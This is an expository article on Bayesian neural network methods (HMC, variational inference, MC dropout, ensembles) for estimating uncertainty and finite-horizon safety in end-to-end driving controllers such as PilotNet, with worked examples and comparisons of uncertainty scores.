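# Bayesian neural network uncertainty and finite-horizon safety estimates for end-to-end driving controllers

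## End-to-end driving controllers and Bayesian neural networks

An end-to-end driving controller is a single neural network that takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs driving commands such as a steering angle. The older design uses separate programs to find lanes and obstacles, plan a path and control the steering. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of fixed values. Researchers combine the two to measure how uncertain the right command for each image is, given the training data, and to estimate how likely the car is to complete a drive safely.

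Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, the central study of this combination, give a simple case of what can go wrong without such a measure. A car comes upon an obstacle in the middle of the road, which it could pass on the left or on the right. Suppose that half the drivers in the training recordings steered 10 degrees left at this point and half steered 10 degrees right. If the network outputs $u$ degrees, its average squared error is

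$$\tfrac12(u-10)^2+\tfrac12(u+10)^2=u^2+100,$$

which is smallest at $u=0$. Steering cleanly around either side scores 200 and driving straight into the obstacle scores 100, so training on squared error favours the collision. The output, zero degrees, is also the same number that the network would produce on an empty straight road. A distribution over commands would show the difference, because it would have two peaks with almost nothing between them.

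### Learning to steer from recorded driving

The Oxford experiments used a modified version of PilotNet, also known as DAVE-2, a steering network that the chip maker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the original. NVIDIA's data-collection car had three cameras behind the windshield and recorded the driver's steering alongside the video. The team expressed steering as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, because $r$ becomes infinite on a straight road, while $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. By March 2016 they had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver was following a lane, sampled ten images a second, and included extra curves so that the network would not just learn to go straight.

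At each training step, the network receives an image and outputs a command. The training program compares this with the human driver's command and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the squared difference. This step is repeated many times. PilotNet had nine layers and about 250,000 weights. One layer normalized the image, five convolutional layers slid small filters across it to pick out features, and three fully connected layers turned those features into a steering value. Its early layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road, even though nobody had labelled lane markings or road edges for it.

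On a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, the team counted each human takeover as six seconds. If takeovers on the road lasted as long, 98% would mean about one every five minutes. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of about 10 km between takeovers for early versions on a New Jersey highway, and about 500 km on highways for the best version of 2020, which still used a single front camera.

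### Why small steering errors grow

A network that predicts the driver's steering well on recorded images can still drive badly. In the recordings, the human driver's steering determines where the car is when the camera takes the next image, but once the network is driving, its own steering does. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from slightly too far left, a view that is rare in recordings of a competent driver. The network was trained on fewer such views, so its next error may well be larger.

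NVIDIA's engineers ran into this problem early. They added artificial images to the training set that showed the car shifted from the lane centre or rotated away from the direction of the road, and paired each image with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. Before they had a computer-controlled car, they tried the method on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the network had learned to correct sideways shifts but not rotations. When they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

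Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly a learner's mistakes can accumulate. If a learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps of its own driving. At ten images a second, a minute is 600 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, independent decisions would produce 0.06 mistakes in that minute, while the bound allows 36. The bound is a worst case, and a given stretch of road may produce far fewer mistakes, but in some problems mistakes do grow with the square of the time. In DAgger, the remedy proposed in the same paper, the learner drives, the expert provides the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with these answers added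 to the training data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps.

The quadratic bound applies to choices that are either right or wrong, but steering is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for broad classes of learned policies the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert and the system under control are both smooth and stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, outputting several actions at once and collecting data beyond the expert's usual behaviour. However, in 2026 NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* still described most training methods for self-driving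 as open-loop, meaning that they fit a model to recordings without letting its actions change what happens next.

### A probability distribution over networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the recordings about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps the alternatives. It starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which assigns a probability to each setting $w$ before anyone has looked at the data, often in the form of a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal D$, here pairs of images and steering commands:

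$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

The result, called the posterior, gives high probability to weights that make the recorded commands likely and that the prior did not rule out.

For a new image $o$, each setting of the weights gives its own distribution over commands, $p(u\mid o,w)$. The predictive distribution averages these over the posterior:

$$p(u\mid o,\mathcal D)=\int p(u\mid o,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

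In practice, one draws several weight settings, runs the resulting ordinary networks, called sampled networks, on the same image and averages their outputs. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so every method in this field approximates it.

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal explain the purpose of the extra work in an earlier paper from the same Oxford group, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018). A network trained only on highway images will still return a steering angle when shown a dirt track. If it chooses among classes of steering angle, it will also return a probability for each class, but the chosen class can have a high probability even when the image is far from anything in the training data. These probabilities come from a single setting of the weights, so they don't account for the possibility that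 another setting, equally good on highways, would steer differently on dirt.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. It appears as disagreement among the sampled networks, and more data could reduce it. For example, a few hours of driving on dirt tracks would rule out many of the weight settings that disagree. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, such as glare on the camera, and remains however much data one collects.

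The uncertainty about which way to steer around the obstacle could be aleatoric or epistemic. If the training data contain many such obstacles and drivers passed them on both sides, each sampled network may assign 50% to left and 50% to right. The networks' predictions then match, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data contain hardly any obstacles, half the sampled networks might strongly favor left and the other half right. The average is still 50% for each side, but the uncertainty is now epistemic, and collecting more recordings would help reduce it. Because this average, the predictive distribution, is the same in both cases, researchers also use scores such as mutual information, which measure how much the sampled networks' predictions differ.

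There is some evidence from real roads that a Bayesian network's sampled commands vary more where training data is scarce. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, trained a small Bayesian steering network on more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius. The spread of its sampled commands rose as turns became tighter, and tight turns were also rarer in the data. Epistemic uncertainty should produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than a direct test because tight turns are probably harder to predict for other reasons as well.

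### The closed loop, and two questions about it

Discussing safety requires a model of the whole drive, not just of single images. Michelmore and colleagues divide time into steps indexed by $k$ and use the following terms.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State | $x_k$ | Position, velocity and acceleration of the car and of the vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles around it |
| Observation | $o_k$ | The noisy and partial view of the state that the sensors deliver, here one camera image |
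| Command | $u_k$ | What the controller sets, here the steering angle |
| Policy | $\pi$ | The rule that turns an observation into a command |
| Path | $\omega$ | The sequence of states and commands in one run |
| Safe set | $X$ | The states that count as safe, for example those with the car between two boundary lines |
| Horizon | $T$ | The number of steps over which the car has to stay safe |

At each step the camera turns the state into an image, the policy turns the image into a command, and the command and the surroundings together produce the next state:

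$$x_k \rightarrow o_k \rightarrow u_k=\pi(o_k) \rightarrow x_{k+1}.$$

Randomness comes from noise in the image and from traffic, weather and anything else the controller does not set. The policy is deterministic, even though it comes from a BNN. The Oxford group reduced the predictive distribution for each image to one command, the most probable class of steering angle, so the same image always gives the same steering.

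The paper defines two probabilities with this model. The decision confidence, $\eta_2$, applies to a single frame. It is the probability that a network drawn at random from the posterior would give a command within a set distance of the one the car is about to follow. The finite-horizon safety probability, $\eta_1$, applies to a whole run. It is the probability that the car stays in the safe set at every step up to the horizon. The car can compute $\eta_2$ while it is driving, whereas $\eta_1$ is for people deciding beforehand whether to let the car drive at all, who can estimate it by simulating the drive many times.

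A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. All the training data in the Oxford experiments came from clear weather at noon, and it is quite possible for networks with that background to agree with one another in the rain on a command that takes the car out of its lane. Decision confidence would then be high and safety low. At the obstacle it can go the other way. Suppose that half the sampled networks steer left and half steer right, and the policy commits to left. Decision confidence is then only about 50%, yet the car may pass the obstacle safely every time. (Had the policy taken the average and aimed straight ahead, almost no sampled network would be close to its command, and $\eta_2$ would be near zero.)

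The safety probability is also specific to one controller. Each image depends on all the commands before it, so a test on another driver's recordings would include situations that this controller may never reach and omit those that its own commands lead to. Michelmore and colleagues prefer simulated drives to a held-out set of images for this reason.

### How current systems differ

PilotNet later stopped producing steering angles. Bojarski and colleagues explain that the same angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the slope, and that an angle alone does not indicate where the car is heading. By 2020 the network output seven possible trajectories, including ones for staying in the lane, the stages of a lane change and taking an exit, and a separate navigation system chose one.

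The research systems of 2025 and 2026 go much further in that direction. Many generate a set of candidate trajectories and score them with a second learned component. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) starts from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories and follows the one with the highest score, while *PlanWAM* (2026) generates 64 candidates of eight positions each and scores them on criteria such as time to collision and comfort. Others build on language models. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras, writes out a short chain of reasoning and then outputs 64 waypoints covering about six seconds. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it returns one trajectory per scene by default but can return several. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, accepts up to seven cameras and has 34 billion parameters, about 136,000 times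 as many as the original PilotNet. NVIDIA intends it partly as a teacher for smaller models that run inside the car. The Oxford controller of 2019 was a PilotNet variant that received grayscale images of 64 by 48 pixels from one simulated camera and controlled only the steering, and even in a network that small, only the last few layers were Bayesian.

Systems that choose among several trajectories can avoid the obstacle problem without Bayesian methods, by proposing a path on each side and picking one. These candidates don't replace a posterior, though, because they all come from one setting of the weights and their spread mostly reflects the different things a driver might reasonably do. On an unfamiliar road, 64 similar trajectories could all be wrong.

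## Four ways to approximate the distribution over weights

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as a fraction, and the difficulty lies in the denominator. For any one setting of the weights, a computer can work out the numerator, $p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)$, by running the network over the training data once. The denominator adds up the numerator over every possible setting:

$$p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

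This integral has an exact formula for some simple models, such as a weighted sum of fixed features with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. The nonlinear layers of a neural network rule out such a formula. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying just two values for each of PilotNet's 250,000 weights would take $2^{250{,}000}$ runs over the data.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all produce sampled networks without computing the integral. Michelmore and colleagues used the first three for their 2019 driving controllers.

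### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The denominator is the same for every setting of the weights, so it cancels when one compares two settings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses this to walk from setting to setting in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs the training data, a prior and the gradient of

$$U(w)=-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)-\log p(w),$$

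which is low where the posterior is high. One can picture $U$ as a landscape and the current weights as the position of a ball rolling over it. Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum $r$, with one number per weight, from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the rolling with a series of leapfrog steps of size $\Delta$. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half:

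$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta\,r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

3. Compute the total energy $H=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and at the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise, stay at the old weights and record them again.

An exact simulation of the rolling would conserve energy, so the algorithm would accept every proposal. Finite steps introduce errors, which the third stage corrects. The output is a list of weight settings, with the early ones discarded because they still depend on the starting point. HMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, and its samples follow the true posterior if it runs for long enough.

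That can be very long. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They recommend a trajectory of length $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation. On a Gaussian landscape the ball then completes a quarter of an oscillation, and its final position depends only on the random push it received. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample took

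$$\frac{\pi\sqrt{1/5}}{2}\div 10^{-5}\approx 70{,}248$$

leapfrog steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. Larger steps would have been cheaper, but the acceptance rate fell from 72.2% at a step size of $10^{-5}$ to 12.5% at $5\times10^{-4}$. The team spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU processors, ran three separate chains and kept 720 samples. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary training passes over the data. They present HMC as a reference for judging cheaper methods and consider it impractical for most real uses.

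The Oxford group's HMC used ten leapfrog steps per proposal, though on far fewer weights. Short trajectories tend to leave each sample close to the last, so even many samples may cover only a small part of the posterior. A long run doesn't guarantee full coverage either, because the samples can't show whether the chain has missed a region.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference (VI) turns the problem into optimization. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and adjusts its settings until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Training maximizes

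$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term favours weights that explain the recorded steering, while the second penalizes moving away from the prior. This works because

$$\log p(\mathcal D)=\mathcal L(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\big).$$

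The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so any increase in $\mathcal L$ reduces the mismatch with the posterior by the same amount, even though nobody can compute the mismatch.

At each training step, the program draws $z_i$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight, sets $w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i z_i$, runs the network with these weights on a batch of images, and uses the gradient to update $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. Training produces two numbers per weight, about 500,000 in total for PilotNet. Sampling another network from them takes almost no computation.

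Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, note that mean-field VI tends to underestimate uncertainty because it can't represent correlations between weights. Suppose two features, such as a painted line and the edge of the asphalt, always appear together in the training images. The data then determine the sum of their two weights fairly well, but not how that sum is divided between them. If each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99, the best independent Gaussians each have a variance of $1-0.99^2\approx0.02$, or a standard deviation of 0.14. For an image with both features at equal strength, the true standard deviation of the output is 0.14 and the approximate one is 0.20, which is a tolerable error. For an image with the painted line but no asphalt edge, which never occurs in the training data, the true value is 1 but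 the approximation still gives 0.14, so the sampled networks would agree with one another seven times too closely.

Storing the correlations between all of PilotNet's weights would take about 31 billion numbers. Le Folgoc and colleagues used a compromise that stores only a few directions of correlation. On a regression problem with ten weights and a known posterior, the mismatch between the approximation and the posterior was 3.2 for independent Gaussians, 3.8 with two directions, 4.2 with four, and 0.8 with ten, so a more flexible family doesn't guarantee a better fit. A single Gaussian has only one peak, with or without correlations.

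### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. It switches off each neuron with probability $p$ at each training step, and is normally turned off when training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. Each random pattern of switched-off neurons, called a mask, gives a slightly different network, and they treat these networks as samples from an approximate posterior. A companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), links this to VI by choosing a $q$ that multiplies a layer's learned weights by random zeros and ones, which makes sampling from $q$ the same operation as dropout. The training objective is the usual prediction error plus a penalty on large weights.

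While the car is driving, the controller runs each image through the network many times, with a new mask each time. In the Oxford group's 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues set $p=0.05$ and ran 128 copies of each image through the network in one batch. A desktop PC with an Intel i5 processor kept up with the simulator's six frames per second. Dropout also needs no extra storage. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (2023) points out that VI has to store the parameters of its distribution and an ensemble has to run several separate networks. The passes still take time on weaker hardware, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a device with limited resources may be unable to run them in parallel.

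Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but with a fixed dropout rate it can shrink only if the weights do. If a neuron contributes $mx$ to the next layer and dropout removes it with probability $p$, the standard deviation of that contribution is $|mx|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p=0.1$ this is 30% of $|mx|$, however many images the network learned $m$ from. The weights also determine the steering output, so training can't freely shrink them to reduce uncertainty.

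Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, let the data set the rate. Gradient-based training can't adjust the probability of a switch that is either on or off, so they replaced the switch with a smooth version,

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small $t$ pushes $\tilde z$ towards 0 or 1, and it exceeds one half with probability $p$. The objective has a term that pulls $p$ towards 0.5, and the prediction error outweighs it more and more as the dataset grows. The team tried this on noisy points along a straight line. As they went from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates dropped from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as it should.

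Amini and colleagues chose a form of dropout suited to camera images for their 2018 steering network. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, each a grid that records where one filter found its pattern. Neighbouring cells of a grid are strongly correlated, so if dropout removes one cell, most of its information survives next door. Spatial dropout, an existing technique, switches off whole feature maps instead, and Amini and colleagues used it to estimate uncertainty in steering. They applied dropout after every layer and kept each unit with probability 0.9 in the convolutional layers and 0.5 in the fully connected ones. The network ran in real time on the car's own computer, and they designed a shared controller around it,

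$$u=(1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{network}}+\sigma\,u_{\text{human}},$$

with $\sigma$ proportional to the variance of the sampled commands, so that the human driver gets more control when the samples disagree.

Training converged faster with spatial dropout than with ordinary dropout, and the error score, which is the steering error divided by the predicted variance, fell from 2.67 to 1.74. The score penalizes a network that is wrong and confident. But doubling every variance would halve the score without making the uncertainty more informative, so the improvement alone doesn't establish that spatial dropout gives higher uncertainty on images where the steering error is larger.

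### Objections to dropout as Bayesian inference

KL divergence is undefined when $q$ gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under $p$. Dropout with a Gaussian prior has this problem because dropout's $q$ puts all its probability on a finite list of weight settings, one for each mask, and the prior gives any single setting a probability of zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) conclude in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the objective dropout supposedly optimizes doesn't exist in standard variational inference.

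Hron and colleagues also propose a fix. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian, and Gal had separately suggested rounding all the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that as the Gaussians narrow and the grid gets finer, both approaches lead to the same objective, after subtracting a constant that doesn't affect training. They call this objective the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those already used in dropout training, so the training procedure doesn't need to change. They leave open whether the best $q$ by this measure is a sensible approximation to the posterior.

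Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that dropout approximates the posterior poorly. In their regression problem with ten weights, dropout gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible models, none of them the true one, so the true model has probability zero. This test is too harsh, because a finite ensemble would fail it too. Their stronger objection is that all 1,024 models come from a single learned set of weights with some set to zero, so the data can't move one model without moving others. Dropout produces many peaks even if the true posterior has one, and if the posterior has two, it can't place a group of models on each. In their view, dropout in effect attaches an on/off switch to every weight and draws the switches from the prior, without learning from the data which ones should be on.

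Learning the dropout rates partly addresses this, because the data then influence the rates. But Concrete Dropout learns only one rate per layer, which is a very coarse description of the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training.

### Deep ensembles

An ensemble, the simplest of the four methods, averages the predictions of several networks that share an architecture but are trained from different random starting weights. Five members need five times the training, storage and running time of a single network. A small ensemble gives a rough measure of disagreement, and its members can share a mistake if they all learned it from the same data.

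Researchers disagree about whether ensembling is Bayesian. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights looks for a peak of the posterior, called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, so an ensemble is a collection of approximate peaks. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) uses ensembles as its posterior approximation. Others object that ensembling doesn't weight its members by posterior probability. Adding members gives a better picture of where training tends to end up, which may not match the posterior. HMC does converge to the posterior, so comparing ensembles with it can show how much this mismatch matters in practice.

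### How close the approximations come

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Izmailov and colleagues compared their long HMC runs with each method that needed less computation. They measured accuracy and how often each method chose the same class as HMC. They also used CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images.

| Method | Accuracy, original images | Same class as HMC, original images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
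|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

The ensemble was closer to HMC than mean-field VI was, both in the classes it chose and in the probabilities it gave them. Izmailov and colleagues take this as evidence that ensembles approximate Bayesian prediction better than some methods generally accepted as Bayesian. That is a fair reading of these tests, although running 50 networks in a car would take a lot of computing power. The comparison did not include dropout.

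The HMC samples also show why a single Gaussian fits badly. On a plane through three samples from one chain, the posterior had three peaks that looked separate, yet the chain had moved between them. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the variation across chains was nearly equal to the variation within each chain, so the predictions had mostly settled. Some individual weights still differed widely between chains, so even this computation had not fully explored the space of weights.

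### Fixed layers in the Oxford controllers

Michelmore and colleagues recorded their training data in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, partly by driving manually and partly with its built-in autopilot. The data covered a right turn at a roundabout, a straight road, and a straight road with a stationary vehicle in the way. They recorded steering on a scale from −1 to 1, divided the scale into intervals of 0.1, and trained the network to predict the interval.

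The team first trained the dropout network for 25 passes over the data, with Concrete Dropout on the final three layers. The learned dropout rates were 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08. The convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer had fixed weights. For VI and HMC, the team kept these early layers and fed their output into four new fully connected layers with Gaussian priors. VI fitted an independent Gaussian to each weight in the new layers, while HMC sampled the weights.

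This makes the problem much smaller, but it limits what the uncertainty can register. Write the fixed layers as a function $\phi$ that turns an image into a list of features, and the random layers as $g$, so that a sampled network computes $g(\phi(o),w)$. If two images have the same features, then

$$\phi(o_1)=\phi(o_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(\phi(o_1),w)=g(\phi(o_2),w)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

If the fixed layers discard whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar object from empty road, every sampled network steers as it would on the empty road, and any score based on their disagreement stays at its empty-road value. Neither more samples nor a perfect posterior over the last layers would help. The random layers can still react to a strange image if the early layers produce strange features from it. All three Oxford controllers shared the same early layers, so agreement among them about an image is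 not independent evidence that the image is familiar. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* describes dropout in only some layers as a mixture of single best estimates and Bayesian ones, and reports that some networks performed much better with dropout before every layer. Amini and colleagues' network was random throughout, so it avoids this particular limit of fixed layers.

As models have grown, so has the reason to keep most layers fixed. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. Mean-field VI over all of them would store 68 billion numbers, and an ensemble of five would store 170 billion. Dropout would add no parameters, but 128 samples would require 128 passes through the part of the model after the first random layer. HMC with the 2021 recipe would need tens of thousands of gradients over the full training set for each sample. If only the last layers are random, the model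 can run its fixed part once per image, and the added storage and computation depend only on the size of the random part.

### Bayesian averaging on unfamiliar images

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images, but on the corrupted images it did no better than a single ordinary network. With the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single MAP network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) attribute this poor performance to the posterior itself.

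The paper's simplest example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the border are always black. Black pixels have the value zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore give no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and in a sampled network they are random numbers. If noise brightens the border at test time, the network multiplies the noise by these random numbers and passes the result on. A MAP network doesn't have this problem, because the penalty on large weights has pushed the unused ones to zero. The paper proves the same for any linear relation that holds across all the training inputs, and for convolutional layers when the relation holds across small patches of the images.

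The effect can be drastic. On MNIST images with added fog or extra brightness, one Bayesian network dropped to the level of random guessing while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90%. Ensembles avoid the problem because they average MAP solutions, and dropout largely does because it is a modification of MAP training. Mean-field VI also held up well in these tests. Their robustness to corruption thus comes partly from departing from the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer, with variance

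$$\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Directions that never vary in the training data then get weights close to zero. Accuracy improved on most corruptions, but on photographs with altered contrast the Bayesian average was still worse than a single network.

These experiments used small image classifiers, and the Oxford controllers differ in that their first layers were not random. According to the paper, the argument also applies to later layers, where a neuron that outputs zero on all the training data acts like the black pixel. Suppose one of the fixed features is zero in every clear-noon image and becomes active in rain. Accurate HMC would give it random weights, so the sampled commands would scatter, which would be useful as a warning but would make the steering worse. In the dropout network, the penalty on large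 weights would have pushed the feature's weight close to zero. The feature would then have little effect on most samples, so the steering might be steadier, but the sampled networks could still agree as closely as they would without rain.

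## From sampled networks to a steering command and an uncertainty score

Each network sampled from the posterior produces a steering command, but the car can follow only one at a time, so the rule that turns these commands into a single angle is part of the controller. Two cars with the same posterior but different rules can drive differently, and each then has its own finite-horizon safety probability.

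### Choosing one command

Michelmore and colleagues (2018) used a controller that output a single steering angle, and steered by the mean of 128 dropout passes. Averaging works well when the commands cluster around one value. If nine in ten sampled networks steer straight and the tenth steers 10 degrees to one side, the average is only one degree from straight. But if there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and half the networks steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right, the average sends the car straight into it.

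Choosing the most likely class avoids a steering command midway between left and right. Another controller in the 2018 study divided the steering range into 200 classes of 0.25 degrees. Each pass counted as one vote for its top class, and the car followed the class with the most votes. The 2019 controllers of Michelmore and colleagues also followed the most likely class. But counting votes and averaging probabilities can give opposite answers. If two networks give left a probability of 0.51 and a third gives right a probability of 1, left wins the vote by two to one, but the average probability of right is 0.66. The result also depends on the width of the classes. If 60% of the probability is on the left, spread evenly over three neighbouring classes, and 40% is in one class on the right, the most likely class is on the right.

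A controller could also draw a new network for every image and follow that network's command. At the obstacle, it would then choose left or right with equal probability ten times a second. The chance that ten commands in a row go to the same side is 1 in 512, and the average of ten commands is typically about 3 degrees from zero, so the car would wobble towards the obstacle. In practice it might do better, because once the car has drifted left, the next image shows more room on the left and more of the networks may steer that way. A vote among freshly drawn networks has the same weakness near a tie, because the winner can change at random from frame to frame.

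If the controller instead draws one network at the start and keeps it for the whole drive, it passes on the left in half the drives and on the right in the other half. But it also keeps that network's faults. If one sampled network in ten would hit the obstacle, one drive in ten ends in a collision, however well the other nine steer. With a new draw for every image, faulty networks would control about a tenth of the frames in every drive, and the outcome would depend on whether the other networks could recover from the faulty commands. In a vote, the faulty networks would lose whenever the others agreed.

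Michelmore and colleagues define the safety probability for a deterministic rule that maps images to commands. A network that is sampled once and kept is such a rule, but sampling a new network for each image makes the policy random, so simulated runs must include that sampling too. Their method can estimate safety for any of these rules, but an estimate for one rule doesn't apply to another.

Some current planners make a random choice at every frame without having a distribution over weights. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that refines random noise into a path of eight positions covering two seconds. The model produces 128 candidate paths per image, and the car follows one picked at random. In one lane change just before a collision, the candidates differed in speed and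 the randomly picked path was a poor one.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose that $n$ sampled networks have processed the same image. For controllers that output an angle, the usual score is the predictive variance. With $u_i$ as the command of network $i$ and $\bar u$ as the average, Michelmore and colleagues computed it in 2018 as

$$\frac1\tau+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(u_i-\bar u)^2.$$

The constant $1/\tau$ represents noise in the recorded steering. With $\tau=0.00328$, it was about 305 for every image, so only the sum could differ between frames.

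Controllers that choose among classes allow more scores. Let $p_i(c)$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, let $\bar p(c)$ be the average over the networks, and let $f$ be the number of networks whose top class is the most popular one. The variation ratio is the share of networks that prefer some other class:

$$\text{variation ratio}=1-\frac fn.$$

Predictive entropy measures how widely the averaged probability is spread over the classes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat:

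$$H=-\sum_c\bar p(c)\ln\bar p(c).$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks, leaving the part of the spread that comes from their disagreement:

$$I=H-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(-\sum_c p_i(c)\ln p_i(c)\Big).$$

Decision confidence measures agreement with the chosen command $\pi(o)$. Writing $f^w(o)$ for the command of a network with weights $w$, it is

$$\eta_2=P\big(|f^w(o)-\pi(o)|\le\epsilon\big),$$

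where $w$ is a random draw from the posterior and $\epsilon$ is the distance within which two commands count as the same.

The table gives these scores for three sets of ten networks that choose between left and right. In the first two sets, the average prediction is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and the car goes left. For $\eta_2$, each network's command is its top class, and $\epsilon$ is small enough that left and right count as different.

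| The ten networks | Entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio | $\eta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give left 0.6 and right 0.4 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Six are certain of left, four of right | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Five give left 0.51, five give right 0.51 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Entropy can't distinguish the first two rows, although the uncertainty is aleatoric in one and epistemic in the other. Mutual information separates them, but it is zero in the first row, where every network gives the other side a 40% chance. Decision confidence is at its maximum there, so a warning based on $\eta_2$ alone would not go off. In the third row the networks give almost identical predictions, yet the variation ratio and $\eta_2$ show an even split because they use only each network's top class.

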